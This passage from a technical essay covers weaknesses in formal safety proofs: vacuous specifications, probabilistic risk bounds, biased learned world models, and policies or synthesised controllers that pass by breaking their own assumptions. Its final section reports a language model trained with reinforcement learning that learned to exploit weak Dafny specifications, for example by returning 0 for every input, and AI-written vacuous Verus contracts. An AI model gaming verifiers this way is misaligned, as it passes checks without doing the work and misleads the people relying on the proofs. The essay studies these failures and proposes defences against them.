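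The paper applies this to models of the Therac-25 and Therac-20. Both are safe if the nurse follows the normal procedure, which is to choose the type of beam, press Enter, wait for the message "beam ready", and fire. If the nurse instead chooses an electron beam, then moves the cursor back up and changes it to X-rays, the Therac-20 model remains safe. But the Therac-25 model can fire before the flattener, a component that must be in place for X-rays, has moved into position. This happened in some of the real overdoses. When the researchers changed the Therac-25 model's software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in place, the model became as robust as the Therac-20 model.

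Another example is a pump that gives patients pain relief. The pump passes the safety check if the nurse plugs it in, gives the treatment and then unplugs it. It remains safe if the nurse changes some of the settings at unexpected times, but not if somebody unplugs it during treatment, a possibility the original world model left out.

Testing every deviation is impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each transition the modeller might add. The paper's method instead starts with a world in which every transition is possible and works out which added transitions to block. With a shortcut that skips redundant combinations, it took less than five seconds on each of the paper's examples, although the largest had only 11 states in its world model. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially.

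The method also adds transitions only between existing states. The empty-crossing model has no state with a person in it, so the modeller would have to add one before the method could account for that hazard.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. It uses simulations to search for small deviations that cause a violation. Finding one shows how small a change can make the controller fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the controller is safe under the deviations that weren't tested.

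## Check guarantees stated as probabilities or over continuous signals

Many safety claims allow a small risk, such as "harm has probability at most 0.001". Such a claim can pass all the checks described so far even though every policy would meet it. In the understated model, where a person is on the crossing at one look in 10,000, a solver can produce a run in which a person appears. The careful policy meets the requirement AG (person → ¬go) non-vacuously, and once the modeller deletes the policy, the verifier finds runs that end in harm. But even the worst-case policy in this model causes harm with probability only about 0.0005.

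These checks establish only that harm is possible. For a claim about probability, the modeller also needs to know how likely harm would be under a bad policy.

### The greatest risk that any policy could cause

The world models of the crossing are all Markov decision processes: the policy chooses the actions, and the model supplies the probabilities of what happens next. To find the greatest probability of harm under any policy, the verifier can work backwards from the end of the run. A cart with no looks left has halted, so the probability is 0. Otherwise, the maximum depends on what the next look shows:

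- If a person is there, choosing Go causes harm for certain, so the maximum is 1.
- If the crossing is clear, choosing Go ends the run safely. Waiting is at least as dangerous, so the maximum is the one for a cart with one look fewer.

If a person is there with probability p, and Vₖ is the maximum with k looks left, then

Vₖ = p + (1 − p)Vₖ₋₁

Starting from V₀ = 0, the full model gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.3439 and 0.40951, which equals 1 − 0.9⁵. The worst-case policy makes the choices that produce this maximum. The verifier finds the minimum by taking the safer choice at each step, which gives 0 and the careful policy. The reckless policy always goes at the first look, so its probability of harm is p.

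If a run can continue indefinitely, there is no last step to start from. The verifier can instead start with 0 for every state except harm and repeat the update until the values settle. These values approach the maximum from below, so stopping too early understates the risk. Exact methods also exist, and their running time is polynomial in the size of the model (Piribauer, Baier and colleagues, 2021, *Quantified Linear Temporal Logic over Probabilistic Systems*).

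Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing safety specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic, a relative of CTL that sets limits on probabilities. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version with separate operators for the maximum and minimum probabilities over policies. The modeller can therefore use a model checker to determine whether any policy could exceed the limit. This is the numerical version of removing the policy.

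If the modeller knows only that a person is there with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the verifier should use the worst value in that range for each policy. This gives 0.2 for the reckless policy and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, for the maximum.

### Compare the policy with a reckless one

The modeller can now report the bound for the policy under test beside the maximum over all policies and the figure for an obviously reckless reference policy. The table shows this comparison for one more policy, the careful one with a sensor that misses one person in 100, and one more world model, in which a person is present at each look with probability 0.0005.

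| Probability of harm | Full model (0.1) | Extra model (0.0005) | Understated model (0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful policy, imperfect sensor | 0.00111 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Reckless reference policy | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum over all policies | 0.40951 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

In the understated model, the maximum is below the limit of 0.001, so the world model guarantees the specification and the proof provides no evidence about the policy. In the extra model, the maximum is above the limit, so some policies fail. The proof rules out only policies that seek people out, because the reckless policy still passes. A cart could therefore meet the specification without ever looking at the crossing, and the modeller would miss this without the reference policy.

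A policy's contribution is the risk it removes in a given world model, calculated as the risk under the reference policy minus the risk under the policy being tested. For the cart with the imperfect sensor, this is about 0.099 in the full model and 0.0001 in the understated one. The ratio of the two risks is similar in both models, at about 90 in the full model and 100 in the understated one. Because the ratio depends little on how often people appear, it describes the policy fairly well even if nobody knows that frequency, but it also hides the fault in the understated model.

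A sensible reference policy does the same job as the policy under test but lacks the precaution that the safety claim relies on. The modeller should choose it before seeing the results. For a capable agent, the maximum over all policies may be close to 1 in any realistic world model, because some sequence of actions would do great harm. The reference policy is then the more informative comparison, unless the worry is that the agent might cause harm deliberately.

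A low maximum isn't always a mistake, since a crossing on a disused road may really be that quiet. In that case, the evidence for safety has to come from counting pedestrians rather than from analysing the cart.

### Related definitions in the literature

Piribauer and colleagues extended vacuity checking to probabilistic systems. They still replace one part of the requirement, but count that part as irrelevant if, under every policy, no replacement changes the result except on runs with a total probability of zero. In one of their examples, the requirement is two conditions joined by "or". The first holds with probability 1 because the system almost surely keeps returning to a certain state, so the second is irrelevant by their definition. An ordinary vacuity check would count the second as relevant because of runs that never return to that state.

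This definition flags the careful policy's proof in the empty-crossing model but accepts it in the understated model. Replacing "go" with "true" gives the requirement that no person ever appears, which fails with a small but nonzero probability of 0.0001 under the careful policy. Piribauer and colleagues leave "more probabilistic" definitions of vacuity to future work.

*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) presents a method more similar to the comparison with the maximum. It measures how much a component matters by letting an adversary control that component, alone or with others, and checking whether the rest of the system can still meet the specification. It combines the results using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each player adds to the possible teams. In the full model with the gate, an adversary can do harm only by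 controlling both the policy and the gate, so each gets an importance of ½. Each test gives only a yes or a no, so the method would not show that harm is improbable.

Other work addresses related problems. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility among the players in a probabilistic model. Ben-David and Kupferman use probabilities to rank vacuity warnings, but those probabilities don't come from the world model.

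None of these definitions compares a policy's risk with that of a reference policy in the same world model. This comparison is best seen as a calculation from standard quantities, and it has no published record of finding errors in real models.

### Averages over several world models

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a distribution over world models instead of just one. Suppose a modeller is unsure whether the full model or the empty-crossing model is right and gives each a weight of ½. The average probability of harm is 0.05 for the reckless policy and about 0.2 for the worst-case policy. Since harm is clearly possible in this mixture, the modeller has no reason to suspect that half of it contains no people.

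The average becomes more misleading if the modeller updates the weights on data that happen to show only clear looks. Every look is clear in the empty-crossing model, but a look is clear with probability 0.9 in the full model, so each clear look multiplies the full model's relative weight by 0.9. After 44 clear looks in a row, the reckless policy's average risk falls below 0.001. After 58, the worst-case policy's average risk is also below 0.001, so every policy passes.

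This is reasonable if the looks are a fair sample, because the full model would produce 58 clear looks in a row only about 0.2% of the time. It isn't reasonable if somebody collected the data at night. A single look with a person in it would rule out the empty-crossing model, but the data may never include one.

Calculating the three probabilities separately in each world model solves this. They are all 0 in the empty-crossing model, which can't be seen from the average.

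Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, discuss the same weakness of averaging. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one of the theories is correct. If the member with the correct theory predicts harm but most members don't, a vote will approve the harmful action. Relying on the member who predicts the most harm would avoid this.

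Their method for theories of unequal plausibility ranks them by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, then reports the highest risk among the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, the method keeps the true theory throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For the crossing with α = 0.001, it keeps the full model, and reports a risk of 0.1 for the reckless policy, until there have been 66 clear looks in a row.

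Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the method was so cautious that it rejected almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it performed much like averaging.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If every candidate leaves out pedestrians, even the most cautious one predicts no harm to pedestrians.

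(A "vacuous bound" in learning theory is something else, namely a bound too weak to be informative: with equal weights and δ = 0.01, a simpler formula in the same paper says that the reckless policy's probability of harm is at most 10.)

### Learned world models that have seen few accidents

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. Such a simulator can become an understated model even if nobody writes down a false assumption. If people are on a crossing at one look in 10,000, a record of 1,000 looks has about a 90% chance of containing no people. A model that copies the frequencies in a record with no people is the empty-crossing model.

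*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a further bias in driving data. Collisions are rare on public roads, and the drivers who record the data usually brake or swerve in time, so the data show dangerous situations mainly when they ended well. The paper tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, which generate video of what will happen next. For each of 100 real accidents, both models were given the camera image from half a second before the collision and the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12.

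How the models avoided the other collisions matters to anyone who wants to verify a policy in them. Most often, the car in the video left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In other cases, the other vehicle vanished or kept pace so that the two never met. A model that changes the car's path in effect replaces a reckless policy with a careful one, so a comparison with a reckless reference policy would show almost no gap.

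The researchers then trained a model on accident videos as well as routine driving, and it generated the collision in 86 of the 100 cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of similar clips in which none occurred, compared with 2% for the older models. In a test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, each model selected either driving on or braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model selected braking every time, while Vista did so 30% of the time.

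*ReSim* (2025) attributes the problem partly to data that comes almost entirely from competent drivers, so it adds simulated driving with randomly chosen steering and speed. This seems particularly relevant to safety proofs, because a world model must predict the effects of bad policies before anyone can compare a good policy with them.

Robot world models also overpredict success. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean, successful lift from the same instructions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and used 484 of the failures as a test. A model trained only on the standard data rated about 80% of them as successes. After further training on other verified failures, the share fell to between 30% and 43%.

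Xu and colleagues warn that a less optimistic model isn't necessarily a better one. On one set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes both before and after the retraining, but it also rated more than 99% of successes as failures. Neither version did better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure the average difference between the model's ratings of successful and failed actions from the same starting point. Someone checking a safety proof would make a similar mistake by accepting a world model because it gives harm a substantial probability, without checking that the probability depends on what the policy does.

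Even a model that gets the overall failure rate roughly right may be wrong about the causes of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared world models with reference results for five robot policies. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the policies' success rates, but only 0.46 with their rates of planning failures and 0.35 with execution failures. A safety claim about a particular hazard therefore needs its own test.

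Using the model to choose the policy makes these errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but only because the training data did not include the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data about it. An average error rate measured in the main corridor would be a poor guide to the model's errors on the shortcut.

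### Requirements about timed signals

Cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices, combine software with physical processes. Their requirements often concern continuously varying quantities, such as speed, and set time limits in seconds. No algorithm can verify every such system, so engineers often simulate many runs and look for violations. Each run produces a signal, a record of how the quantities change over time, and a signal can satisfy a requirement vacuously.

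*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) defines a vacuous signal as one in which the trigger of an "if A then B" requirement never occurs during the trigger's effective interval, the period in which it can influence the result. Suppose a cart must stop within 2 seconds whenever a person steps onto the crossing in the first 30 seconds. The trigger's effective interval is those 30 seconds. If the first pedestrian steps onto the crossing after 35 seconds, the signal is vacuous even though it contains a pedestrian.

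When one timed condition is nested inside another, their start times add, and so do their end times. If the outer condition covers seconds 1 to 2 and the inner one covers 4 to 6 seconds after that, a trigger inside both has an effective interval from second 5 to second 8.

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the definition to simulations of a car's automatic transmission:

| Requirement | Vacuous signals | Signals that tested the requirement |
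|---|---|---|
| No shift from gear 2 to 1 and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 | 11 |
| No shift out of gear 1 within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 1,994 of 2,000 | 6 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, the car stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds | 97 of 307 | 210 |
| The car reaches 80 within 10 seconds, and engine speed then stays below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 | 4 |

For three of these requirements, a report of 2,000 simulations without a violation would be based on 11 signals or fewer.

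The last row is even weaker than it looks. The requirement uses "and", but Dokhanchi and colleagues tested a formula that uses "if". Their formula is true if, at some moment in the first 10 seconds, the conditional "if the car is at 80 or more, engine speed then stays low" holds. A car that starts below 80 satisfies this at the first instant, whatever it does afterwards, so the four remaining signals may not have tested the requirement either.

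They describe the same slip in a survey answer from someone with a background in formal logic. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The answer had "if" in place of "and", which makes it true of every possible signal:

- If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the conditional is true.
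- If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start, so the conditional is true at the start.

They look for such errors before any simulation by checking first whether a specification is always true or never true, then whether it has a redundant requirement, and then whether it has a part that makes no difference. They tried this on 87 specifications written with a graphical tool. Most of the participants who wrote them came from a university and had little experience with requirements, and the others worked in industry. Five specifications failed the first check, nine the second and five the third, a total of 19, or about 22%. The other 68 passed, but they may still not have expressed what their writers meant.

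Continuous quantities need an extra step because conditions on them can overlap. For example, a requirement might be that within 10 seconds, either the speed exceeds 100 or, within a further 10 seconds, it exceeds 80. The first condition is superfluous because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A checker that treats "above 100" and "above 80" as unrelated symbols can't detect this. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split the speeds into ranges that don't overlap, here "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100", and rewrite the requirement using these ranges before checking it.

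## Check that the policy does not pass by breaking its own assumptions

A policy can also satisfy a conditional requirement by making the "if" part false instead of by behaving safely. Many safety proofs about physical systems depend, usually for good reason, on conditions such as the sensors working and the brakes responding. Engineers write these claims as assume-guarantee specifications, which have the form "if the world behaves as assumed, the system is safe".

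*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) compares a policy that can pass by breaking its own assumptions to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### A cart that disables its own sensor

Suppose we add three things to the full model of the crossing:

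- The sensor works at the first look, but it may fail by itself between looks. We call this an outside fault.
- A broken sensor stays broken and always reads "clear".
- The cart has a third action, Disable, which breaks the sensor. Like Wait, it uses up a look.

The careful policy no longer meets the requirement "never harm". If a person is there at the first look, the cart waits. The sensor may then fail and read "clear" at the second look while a person is still there. The modeller therefore adds an assumption:

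G works → G ¬harm

G p means that p holds throughout a single run, and every run must satisfy the formula. So if the sensor works at every look of a run, that run must contain no harm. (Writing AG works → AG ¬harm would be a mistake. One run with a fault would make the "if" part false for the whole model, and even the worst-case policy would pass.)

Two new policies exploit the assumption. The sabotaging policy chooses Disable at the first look and Go at the second, whatever the sensor reads. The impatient policy chooses Go if the first look is clear. If a person is there, it chooses Disable and then Go at the second look.

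Both policies meet the specification, because they never do harm while the sensor works. If we ignore outside faults, the sabotaging policy does harm with probability 0.1, and the impatient policy does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The reckless policy does harm as often as the sabotaging policy but fails the specification.

In the earlier examples of antecedent failure, the fault was usually in the world model. Here the world model may be accurate, and the policy causes the failure. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an engineer asks an optimiser for the policy that meets the specification and chooses Go soonest on average. If there are no outside faults, the optimiser will return the impatient policy, which needs 1.1 looks on average. The careful policy needs about 1.11 because it sometimes has to wait more than once.

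Two of the earlier checks, the example run and the removal test, reveal no problem, because people appear in the model and the most permissive policy fails the specification. The vacuity check flags the sabotaging policy, because the sensor stops working on every run, but it doesn't flag the impatient policy, which crosses with a working sensor on most runs.

Proof coverage gives a better clue because it lists the lines that the proof needs. Disable is on that list, since the proof fails if the modeller changes Disable to Wait in either policy. A reader can then see that the proof depends on breaking the sensor.

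### Synthesis tools find this loophole unasked

Reactive synthesis builds a controller automatically from a specification. It treats this as a game between the controller and the world, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the world does. If the specification is "assumptions → guarantees", the controller can also win by making an assumption false.

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) give an example they ran on a synthesis tool called slugs. A robot must keep visiting two corners of a small maze, and a moving obstacle can block its way. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, which means it must eventually clear the passage.

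The robot should wait for the obstacle to pass and then go through. Under the policy that slugs produced, it instead waits for the obstacle to leave the lower half of the maze, then parks forever in one of the obstacle's corners. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification requires nothing more of the robot.

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a similar problem with a door. One assumption is that the door always opens eventually. Another, meant to prevent accidents, is that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside. If the robot stands there forever, the two assumptions cannot both hold.

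A controller can break an assumption by doing nothing. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) models a factory in which a robot arm moves products between tools. The specification assumes that raw products keep arriving. Finished products return as raw ones to keep the model finite, so new products arrive only if the arm finishes the old ones. An arm that never moves stops the supply, which breaks the assumption, so the arm meets the specification.

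These are not rare accidents. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. They call a specification non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the world from meeting the assumptions, without meeting the guarantees itself. (GR(1) is a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is relatively fast. It mainly covers requirements that something holds at every step or keeps happening.)

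In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz followed 20 students who used a synthesis tool for a semester. The students often discovered that a specification was not well separated only after watching the controller run. The tool could show them how a controller might break the assumptions, but one such strategy had more than 150 states, and the team called it "quite impossible to follow".

### Require safety until an assumption fails

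One remedy is to read the conditional more strictly, so that the controller must meet its safety guarantees for as long as the world has met its safety assumptions. If the cart could still act after crossing, it could hit a person and then disable the sensor. This would satisfy the plain conditional, but not the stricter one, because the sensor didn't work throughout the run but was still working when the cart hit the person.

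Bloem and colleagues trace this reading to work on GR(1) by Klein and Pnueli, among others. They illustrate it with a client that sends requests to a server. The specification assumes that the client keeps sending requests but never repeats one before the server grants it. The server must grant each request at the next step.

A server that never grants anything prevents the client from sending a second request, which makes the first assumption false. Under the stricter reading, this server fails because it breaks its guarantee while the client is still following the rules.

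This remedy adds no computation to GR(1) synthesis, because the standard algorithm already works this way. But it still accepts a controller that breaks the assumption first, so the sabotaging policy passes by disabling the sensor before it does any harm.

The stricter reading also fails for guarantees without a deadline. If the server only has to grant each request eventually, it can refuse forever without breaking the guarantee at any step. Ehlers and colleagues used the stricter reading, and slugs still produced a robot that trapped an obstacle in a corner, where the obstacle could not move away as assumed.

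### Use only assumptions that the policy cannot break

A second remedy is to check the assumptions before building or verifying any policy. D'Ippolito and colleagues keep the assumptions and replace the guarantee with "false". No controller can achieve "false", so the only way to meet this specification is to break an assumption. If the synthesis tool finds a controller that can do so from any state of the model, the assumptions fail the check. This method resembles a smoke test, but it looks for a policy that can create a contradiction rather than for an existing contradiction.

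The check is no harder than synthesis in terms of complexity class. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, lists a command for the check. If the assumptions pass the check, no controller built from the specification can prevent the world from meeting them.

However, the check rejects many natural specifications, and Bloem and colleagues call its condition "rather strong". In the factory, the arrival of raw products depends on the arm, so the assumption that they keep arriving fails the check. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that each finished product eventually returns as a raw one. An idle arm can't break this assumption because it finishes no products.

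The extended crossing also fails the check because the cart can disable the sensor. The modeller can repair the specification by assuming only that no outside fault occurs.

Another version of this remedy takes into account what information the world could have when it has to act. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) requires that the world have at least one strategy that fulfils the assumption whatever the policy does. The assumption that the car doesn't crash fails this test, because the driver can always steer into a wall.

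*Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues) gives a stricter condition. An assumption is a proper environment specification if every run that satisfies it could come from a world that guarantees the assumption under any policy.

To see the difference, suppose the modeller assumes that if the cart ever rings its bell, a street lamp is on throughout the run. The lamp can guarantee this by always staying on, so the assumption passes the 2018 test. But the assumption also holds on a run in which the lamp stays off and the bell never rings. The assumption is not proper, because no lamp that guarantees it could produce that run. Once the lamp has been off, a later ring would break the assumption.

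An equivalent test is whether, at every point in a run, either the world can guarantee the assumption whatever the policy does, or the assumption can no longer be satisfied. If an assumption fails this test, the modeller can replace it with its core, the largest part that is proper. In the example, the core is "the lamp is always on".

One student team made a similar mistake about timing. It assumed that a robot's engine fault would disappear at the same step the robot reached its starting square. But the world moved first at each step, so the fault's disappearance would have depended on a move the robot had not yet made. The team fixed this by letting the fault disappear one step later.

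Testing whether an assumption is proper can take double-exponential time in the length of the formula. In ordinary synthesis, the stricter reading also makes little practical difference, because if the world can guarantee an assumption, a suitable controller exists under one reading exactly when one exists under the other. The distinction matters more when the controller can't observe everything, or when no strategy guarantees success and the controller can only do its best.

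A proper assumption can still let a sabotaging policy pass. Suppose the model of the crossing has no outside faults, and the modeller assumes that every sensor reading is correct rather than that the sensor works. After Disable, the sensor always reads "clear", which is correct as long as nobody is on the crossing. The world controls the pedestrians as well as the sensor, so it can guarantee correct readings by keeping people away. The assumption is therefore proper, but the sabotaging policy still passes because it does harm only when a reading is wrong.

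### Require the policy to leave the assumptions achievable

A third remedy keeps the assumptions and restricts the policy. Majumdar and colleagues require the policy to always leave the world able to meet the assumptions about things that keep happening. In the maze, this rules out parking in the obstacle's corner, and their algorithm produces a policy that makes the robot wait and then go through.

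No formula about single runs can express this requirement, because it concerns what could happen next as well as what does happen. For a single assumption, such as that a door keeps opening, CTL can express it as `AG EF open`, which means that from every reachable state, some run leads to a state in which the door is open.

The added requirement doesn't change the complexity class of GR(1) synthesis, but in practice it can take much more time and memory. Ehlers and colleagues tested a similar method on a maze of 32 by 32 cells with a robot, an obstacle and a door. Ordinary synthesis took about 28 seconds, while the cooperative version took 464 seconds and nearly three times as much memory. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also describes how to build controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding,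 and gives faster ways to detect specifications that let a controller force an assumption to fail.

"Achievable" is a weak condition, however. If a robot blocks a passage until the obstacle has moved back and forth five times, the assumption is still achievable, because the obstacle could make those moves. But an obstacle that never makes them would stay blocked forever, and the robot would still meet its specification.

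D'Ippolito and colleagues define and then criticise an even weaker criterion, which they call "best effort". A best effort controller may break an assumption only if no other correct controller could have let it hold after the same sequence of events. In one of their examples, the controller may choose either a step that keeps the assumption achievable or a step that makes it unachievable. It still counts as best effort because, after the second step, no other correct controller could make the assumption hold.

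Non-vacuous synthesis applies the vacuity check while building the controller. The tool must produce a controller that has at least one interesting witness for each part of the requirement being tested, which takes more computation. This rules out the sabotaging policy but not the impatient one, because the impatient policy's ordinary crossings supply a witness.

### Separate the policy's effects from outside faults

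For a policy that already exists, the modeller can avoid most of these difficulties with two proofs:

1. List the ways in which each assumption could fail, and mark each one as an outside fault or an effect of the policy's actions.
2. Remove the outside faults from the model, leave everything else unrestricted, and prove that the policy never breaks an assumption. For the crossing, this is AG works.
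3. Put the outside faults back and prove the original conditional specification.

For an assumption that something keeps happening, the second step needs a formula such as AG EF open, which has the weakness just described. If the second step is a requirement about every run, such as AG works, proving it for the most permissive policy shows that no policy can break the assumption, so the modeller need not repeat the proof for each new policy. A proof of AG EF open doesn't carry over to other policies, because the most permissive policy may pass only because it can move away from the door, while a policy that blocks the door forever fails.

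The alternative is a single requirement that no harm occurs unless an outside fault has already occurred. This amounts to using the stricter reading with an assumption the cart can't influence. The table shows both methods applied to the extended crossing example, and its last column gives the probability of harm if there are no outside faults.

| Policy | Conditional specification | Never breaks the sensor | No harm before an outside fault | Probability of harm |
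|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| Reckless | Fails | Passes | Fails | 0.1 |
| Worst-case | Fails | Passes | Fails | 0.40951 |
| Sabotaging | Passes | Fails | Fails | 0.1 |
| Impatient | Passes | Fails | Fails | 0.01 |

The careful policy is the only one that passes both proofs and the only one that meets the single requirement. The two methods can give different results for other policies. A cart that breaks its sensor and then never moves is harmless, so it meets the single requirement, but it fails the proof that it never breaks the sensor.

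The two proofs also work if we assume that every reading is correct. If people can appear at any look, the sabotaging policy fails the second step, because it produces a wrong reading whenever somebody is there at the second look. The earlier test missed this because it could be passed with nobody there at that look.

Both methods depend on the modeller marking the causes correctly. Suppose that driving over rough ground can shake the sensor loose, but the model treats every loose sensor as an outside fault. A policy that steers towards rough ground would then pass. If the model includes probabilities, the modeller can check for this mistake by comparing how often "outside" faults occur under different policies. But if the model uses a fixed fault rate, the comparison will show no difference, even if the rates differ on a real road.

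The methods also place no limits on the policy after a real outside fault. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system may stop serving all of them and still meet its specification. Similarly, if the cart had a warning light for sensor faults, a policy could choose Go whenever the light came on.

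The modeller can prevent this by adding a separate requirement for what happens after a fault, for example that the cart halts when the light is on. Bloem and colleagues also describe synthesis methods that tolerate a limited number of broken assumptions if the system has enough time to recover between them.

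## Check specifications and proofs that an AI wrote

The impatient policy could pass because an optimiser searched for the fastest policy that an engineer's specification allowed. AI systems now also write specifications, models and proofs, and developers often reward them when the verifier returns "yes". Such a system can earn its reward by making the policy safe or by writing a specification or model that makes the proof easy.

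Suppose that 1% of the specifications an AI proposes are vacuous. The AI can always prove these, but it proves non-vacuous ones only 5% of the time because the proofs are hard. Out of 10,000 attempts, it proves 100 vacuous specifications and 495 non-vacuous ones, so about 17% of the accepted proofs are vacuous. If the AI then learns to imitate its accepted attempts and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 80% in the second round and 99% in the third. Human engineers also write vacuous specifications, but they aren't trained for thousands of rounds that reward the mistake.

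### A model that learned to exploit weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write Dafny programs. Each task consisted of an English description, a formal specification and an empty function for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for testing. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing otherwise. It also earned nothing if an automatic check found that it altered the specification or switched off verification.

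The model's average score on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for the partial credit, it must have verified between 53% and 58% of them. Tan then read its answers to five of the test tasks at successive stages of training. The answers had become short and repetitive, and some relied on a fault in the task:

- In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0 for every input.
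- In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer. The model's program called that function.

Tan calls both of these specification hacking, but only the first, the cowbell program, is a safety problem, because the program is wrong and Dafny has still proved that it meets its specification. The farm program gives the right answer, so the fault only spoils the task as a test of the model's ability. The specifications were already weak before training began, and the model learned to exploit them.

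The cowbell specification, like the earlier one that required only a positive height, would probably pass both a vacuity check and a coverage check. The comparison with a reckless reference policy suggests a better test, which is to try an obviously useless program on each task before training and discard any task it passes.

Tan instead asked a stronger language model to rate each task's difficulty, how well its specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering by these ratings reduced a larger collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the test score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower scores suggest that weak specifications had inflated the earlier result, but the new run also used tasks from other sources and a different answer format. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the original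 0.581 came from exploiting faults.

### Vacuous contracts that pass verification

An AI that writes its own specification can write a weak one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VerusEval* using Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. In Verus, a function's specification is a contract with a precondition, which defines the inputs the function accepts, and a postcondition, which defines what the function guarantees about its output. The contract is vacuous if the precondition is never true or the postcondition is always true.

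The study used five language models and four software workflows to generate contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 attempts, and the researchers examined 7,081 of these with three checks:

| Check | What it does | Contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality | Tries to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true | 104 (1.5%) |
| Test cases | Checks that the contract allows correct outputs and rules out wrong outputs and invalid inputs | 1,672 (23.6%) |
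| Comparison | Tries to prove that the contract is equivalent to a reference contract | 3,765 (53.2%) |

Only 42.3% of the accepted attempts completed all three checks without a flag. Fully vacuous contracts were rare, but contracts that omitted necessary requirements were not. For example, one function had to return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's contract required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could have returned [9] and still satisfied the contract.

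The comparison can flag a contract that isn't bad. Verus may have failed to find a proof, or the AI's contract may be stricter than the reference. A failed comparison was the only evidence against 55% of the flagged contracts.

The share of vacuous contracts depended heavily on the workflow. Verus accepted 77.0% of attempts from the AutoVerus workflow and 73.4% of those from StarVerus, which used the same language model. But about 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. Ranking the two by acceptance rate would therefore put AutoVerus first, even though it wrote more vacuous contracts. However, AutoVerus's developers built it to prove contracts that someone else supplies, and the researchers adapted it to write its own.

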